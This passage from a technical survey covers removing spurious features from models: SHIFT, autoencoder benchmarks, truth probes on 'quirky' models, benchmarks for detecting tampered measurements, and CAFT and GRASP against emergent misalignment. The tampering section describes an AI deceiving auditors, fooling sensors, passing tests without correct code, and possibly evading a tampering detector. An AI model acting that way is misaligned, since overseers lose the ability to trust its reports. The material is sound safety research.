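An internal feature can be as ambiguous as a label. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that activates for every such person could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example in the training text distinguishes the two.

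SHIFT avoided this ambiguity partly because Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using The Pile, a large, general text collection that includes passages about female professors and male nurses. They stress that they used no additional labels and no more biographies from the task's dataset. But The Pile probably included much of what the biographies lacked, so the experiment may be closer to the relaxed version of the problem than it appears.

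One reply is that the biographies alone would have been enough to identify the gender features. Some features activated only on female pronouns, which a reader could notice in the nurses' biographies. Such a feature could in principle represent "female pronouns that refer to a nurse", but that explanation is contrived. The reply is plausible because, although gender and profession coincide in each biography, words like "she" and "hospital" occur in different places and can activate different features. The reply would be less convincing for two properties that coincide at every word.

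Truth and expert belief are much harder to separate. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to experts" activate on the same statements wherever the person inspecting them knows the answer. On the remaining statements, that person may share the experts' mistakes. Deciding from examples which of the two a feature represents is then as hard as deciding which of the two the classifier learned.

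Two ways around this have been suggested, but neither is proven. The first is to interpret a feature by its connections to other features as well as by the passages that activate it. For example, it would be a warning sign if a feature for how educated the asker is influenced whether the model calls a statement true. The second is to concentrate on problems where the wrong computation is easy to recognise. A classifier that relies on measurements has to represent something about the cameras on every input, which may be easier to spot than a subtle difference between two kinds of truth.

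Interpretations can also fail to hold on new data. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations and that didn't generalise to ordinary web text. An intervention chosen on data where the spurious and intended features are correlated may likewise stop working where the correlation disappears, which is where the developer needs it. The autoencoder may also miss parts of the computation. In Pythia-70M, the error term $\epsilon(x)$ accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and SHIFT gives a person no way to interpret what it contains.

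### Automated versions and simpler methods

A person can read 67 features, but a larger model could have many more. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the features instead of a person. They applied SHIFT this way to Pythia-70M and to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Switching off the selected features improved the biased classifiers for both models.

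The judge was less reliable than this might suggest. After the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It also tended to overlook features related to a concept.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare autoencoders, so they defined a score for how much of the possible improvement a correction achieves:

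$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy with the features switched off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended feature. In the original experiment, SHIFT would score 0.86 without retraining. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this score in which a probe trained to predict the spurious attribute selects the features to switch off. That version measures how well an autoencoder isolates gender, but it no longer tests whether anyone could recognise gender as irrelevant.

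Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in the score. With 500 features switched off, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with the autoencoder's quality when many features were switched off. It also varied between runs on the same autoencoder, so two single scores had to differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin advises against using the score. These faults affect rankings of autoencoders, but not the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured on balanced biographies, which don't depend on the score.

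Chanin also notes that recent work has cast doubt on sparse autoencoders compared with supervised baselines, which use labels to find a concept directly. So if the developer can label the language of some other text, a direction found from those labels may work better than an autoencoder. The main reason to use an autoencoder would be that she doesn't yet know what to label.

### Probes for what the model knows

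A probe trained on correct answers may likewise detect either truth or another property that fits the same labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) studied the case where the other property is what the model is about to say. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts $23+45=78$ and rejects 68.

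The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where the right answer and the answer the model is trained to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. They then tested the probes on Bob's hardest questions. The best kind of probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, predicted the correct answer with an average AUC of 0.72. The model's own answers had an AUC of 0.59 on those questions and 0.80 on Alice's hard questions. The probe therefore recovered a good part of the information about correct answers that was missing from the model's output on Bob's questions.

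Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over chance. This rule needs no conflict examples, because it measures the advantage on the same kind of data as the probe's training set.

AUC ranged from 0.91 on science questions to 0.54 on one kind of arithmetic. The experiment also doesn't resolve the harder ambiguity of whether a probe detects truth or what informed people believe. People know the answers to its test questions, so both kinds of probe would do equally well.

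Mallen and Belrose also tried to detect when something was wrong without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new example were from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.94. A developer could use it to decide which answers to check, as she would when two models disagree.

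### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for distinguishing real outcomes from tampered measurements. In the simplest, each input is a short Python program with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each carry out actions, and then three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The intended feature is whether the diamond is still there.

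A program can pass all three checks even when the diamond is gone. For example, the robber might replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness after the protector has changed the code that reports the shine and the description. Roger and colleagues call such a program a fake positive, and they call a program that passes the checks with the diamond in place a real positive.

The other datasets contain stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and might deceive its auditors, passages of text altered according to a list of conditions, and programs that may pass their test cases without being correct. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part with harder inputs, some of which are fake positives. The developer has the measurements for every input but the true outcome only for the trusted part, which makes this an instance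 of the relaxed problem.

A method's score is the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones. Simply training on all the measurements may teach a model to recognise what fools the sensors. Roger and colleagues therefore tried several ways to make use of the model's internal representation, including the following:

- **Looking for failed tampering.** When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has interfered with at least one of them. A probe learns to distinguish these inputs from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering.
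- **Looking for unusual inputs.** A probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. Fake positives may look less like the trusted ones than real positives do.
- **Erasing the measurements.** The researchers find the average difference in activations between untrusted inputs with and without all-positive measurements, remove that direction, and train a probe on the trusted part.

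The erasing method works in a simple linear model for a reason that connects it to the earlier discussion of complete correlations. Suppose a real outcome moves the activations by $d_T$, positive measurements move them by $d_M$, and the effects add up. If a share $r$ of the untrusted positives are real, the direction to remove is $d_M+r\,d_T$. In the trusted part, positives and negatives differ by

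$$d_M+d_T=(d_M+r\,d_T)+(1-r)\,d_T.$$

Removing the first bracket leaves only part of $(1-r)\,d_T$, so the probe has to use the outcome. If 40% of the untrusted inputs are real positives and 10% are fake positives, as in the diamond dataset, $r$ is 0.8 and one-fifth of the outcome's contribution is available. With no fake positives, $r$ is 1 and nothing remains. This fits the finding that the erasing method beat the other two when fake positives were relatively common.

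On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted part alone. The paper describes the gap between these methods and a probe trained with the true outcomes as small in one passage and large in another. On the stories, the three methods above beat the baselines but fell far short of such a probe. Looking for failed tampering helped somewhat on the altered texts. No method beat the baselines on the programs with test cases.

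Roger and colleagues point out that the last two datasets contain no strong traces of failed tampering. This might explain the weaker results, but real cases might lack such traces too. They also used the true outcomes to choose which methods to present in the main text, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The datasets also contain no attempts to evade detection, but a system trained against a tampering detector might learn to tamper in ways that leave fewer traces.

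### Blocking a direction during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the wrong rule. A developer who fine-tunes a whole language model can try to keep it from learning that rule in the first place. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It finds a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept and removes it throughout fine-tuning. If $v$ is the direction, with length 1, each activation $x$ becomes

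$$x-(x\cdot v)\,v.$$

An activation of $(4,3)$ with $v=(1,0)$ becomes $(0,3)$, for example. Training then can't lower the loss by making the model rely on that direction.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code. They treat writing such code as the task and a malicious persona as the spurious feature, and every training example has both. Other researchers had earlier found that fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code with an educational purpose didn't produce broad misalignment, which supports separating the task from the persona.

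GRASP changes the weight updates instead of the activations:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. In each adjusted part of the network, find the single strongest pattern in the total change to the weights. This pattern consists of an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

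The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning can't add to its reliance on them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that CAFT may remove information the model needs for the task, and that someone must first identify the unwanted concept.

The table gives percentages for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Task performance is the share of completions that contain insecure code, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning. One version of CAFT finds its directions with sparse autoencoders, and the other uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.

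| Method | Misaligned answers, excluding incoherent ones | Misaligned answers, all | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | not given | 84.8 |
| CAFT with autoencoders | 2.4 | not given | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
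| GRASP, 3 passes through the data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

PCA, the simpler method, reduced misalignment more than autoencoders did but hurt task performance slightly more. The CAFT figures appear to come from the earlier paper rather than a new run, which makes the comparison with GRASP less exact. GRASP's zeros are based on 800 responses, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

In two fine-tuning experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRASP reduced the unwanted effect but didn't remove it. In the first, which used bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers was 2.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.3% with a CAFT-style method and 0.5% with GRASP. The second used financial discussions, 70% of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP limited the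 rise to 0.397. The model's financial advice was better with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than before any fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports CAFT's approach but raises doubts about gradient projection. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%, almost exactly the rate without any intervention. But removing the persona directions from the weight gradients had no effect. The two papers chose their directions differently, which might explain the conflict. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also found that gradient projection worked poorly with a labelled direction, since most of the misalignment measured on coherent answers returned in the second pass through the data.

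GRASP relies on assumptions about the data to find the persona without labels. The spurious feature must push the weights in nearly the same direction on every example, and more strongly than the task does, while the task's effect must be spread over many directions. If the spurious push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.96 with the true spurious pattern, ignoring sampling noise. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the guaranteed alignment is zero.

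These assumptions fit a malicious persona better than the developer's two features. In her collection, the strongest pattern in the weight changes might represent code, language or a mixture. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove it. Without that judgement, GRASP could remove the code feature and leave a classifier that recognises Spanish.
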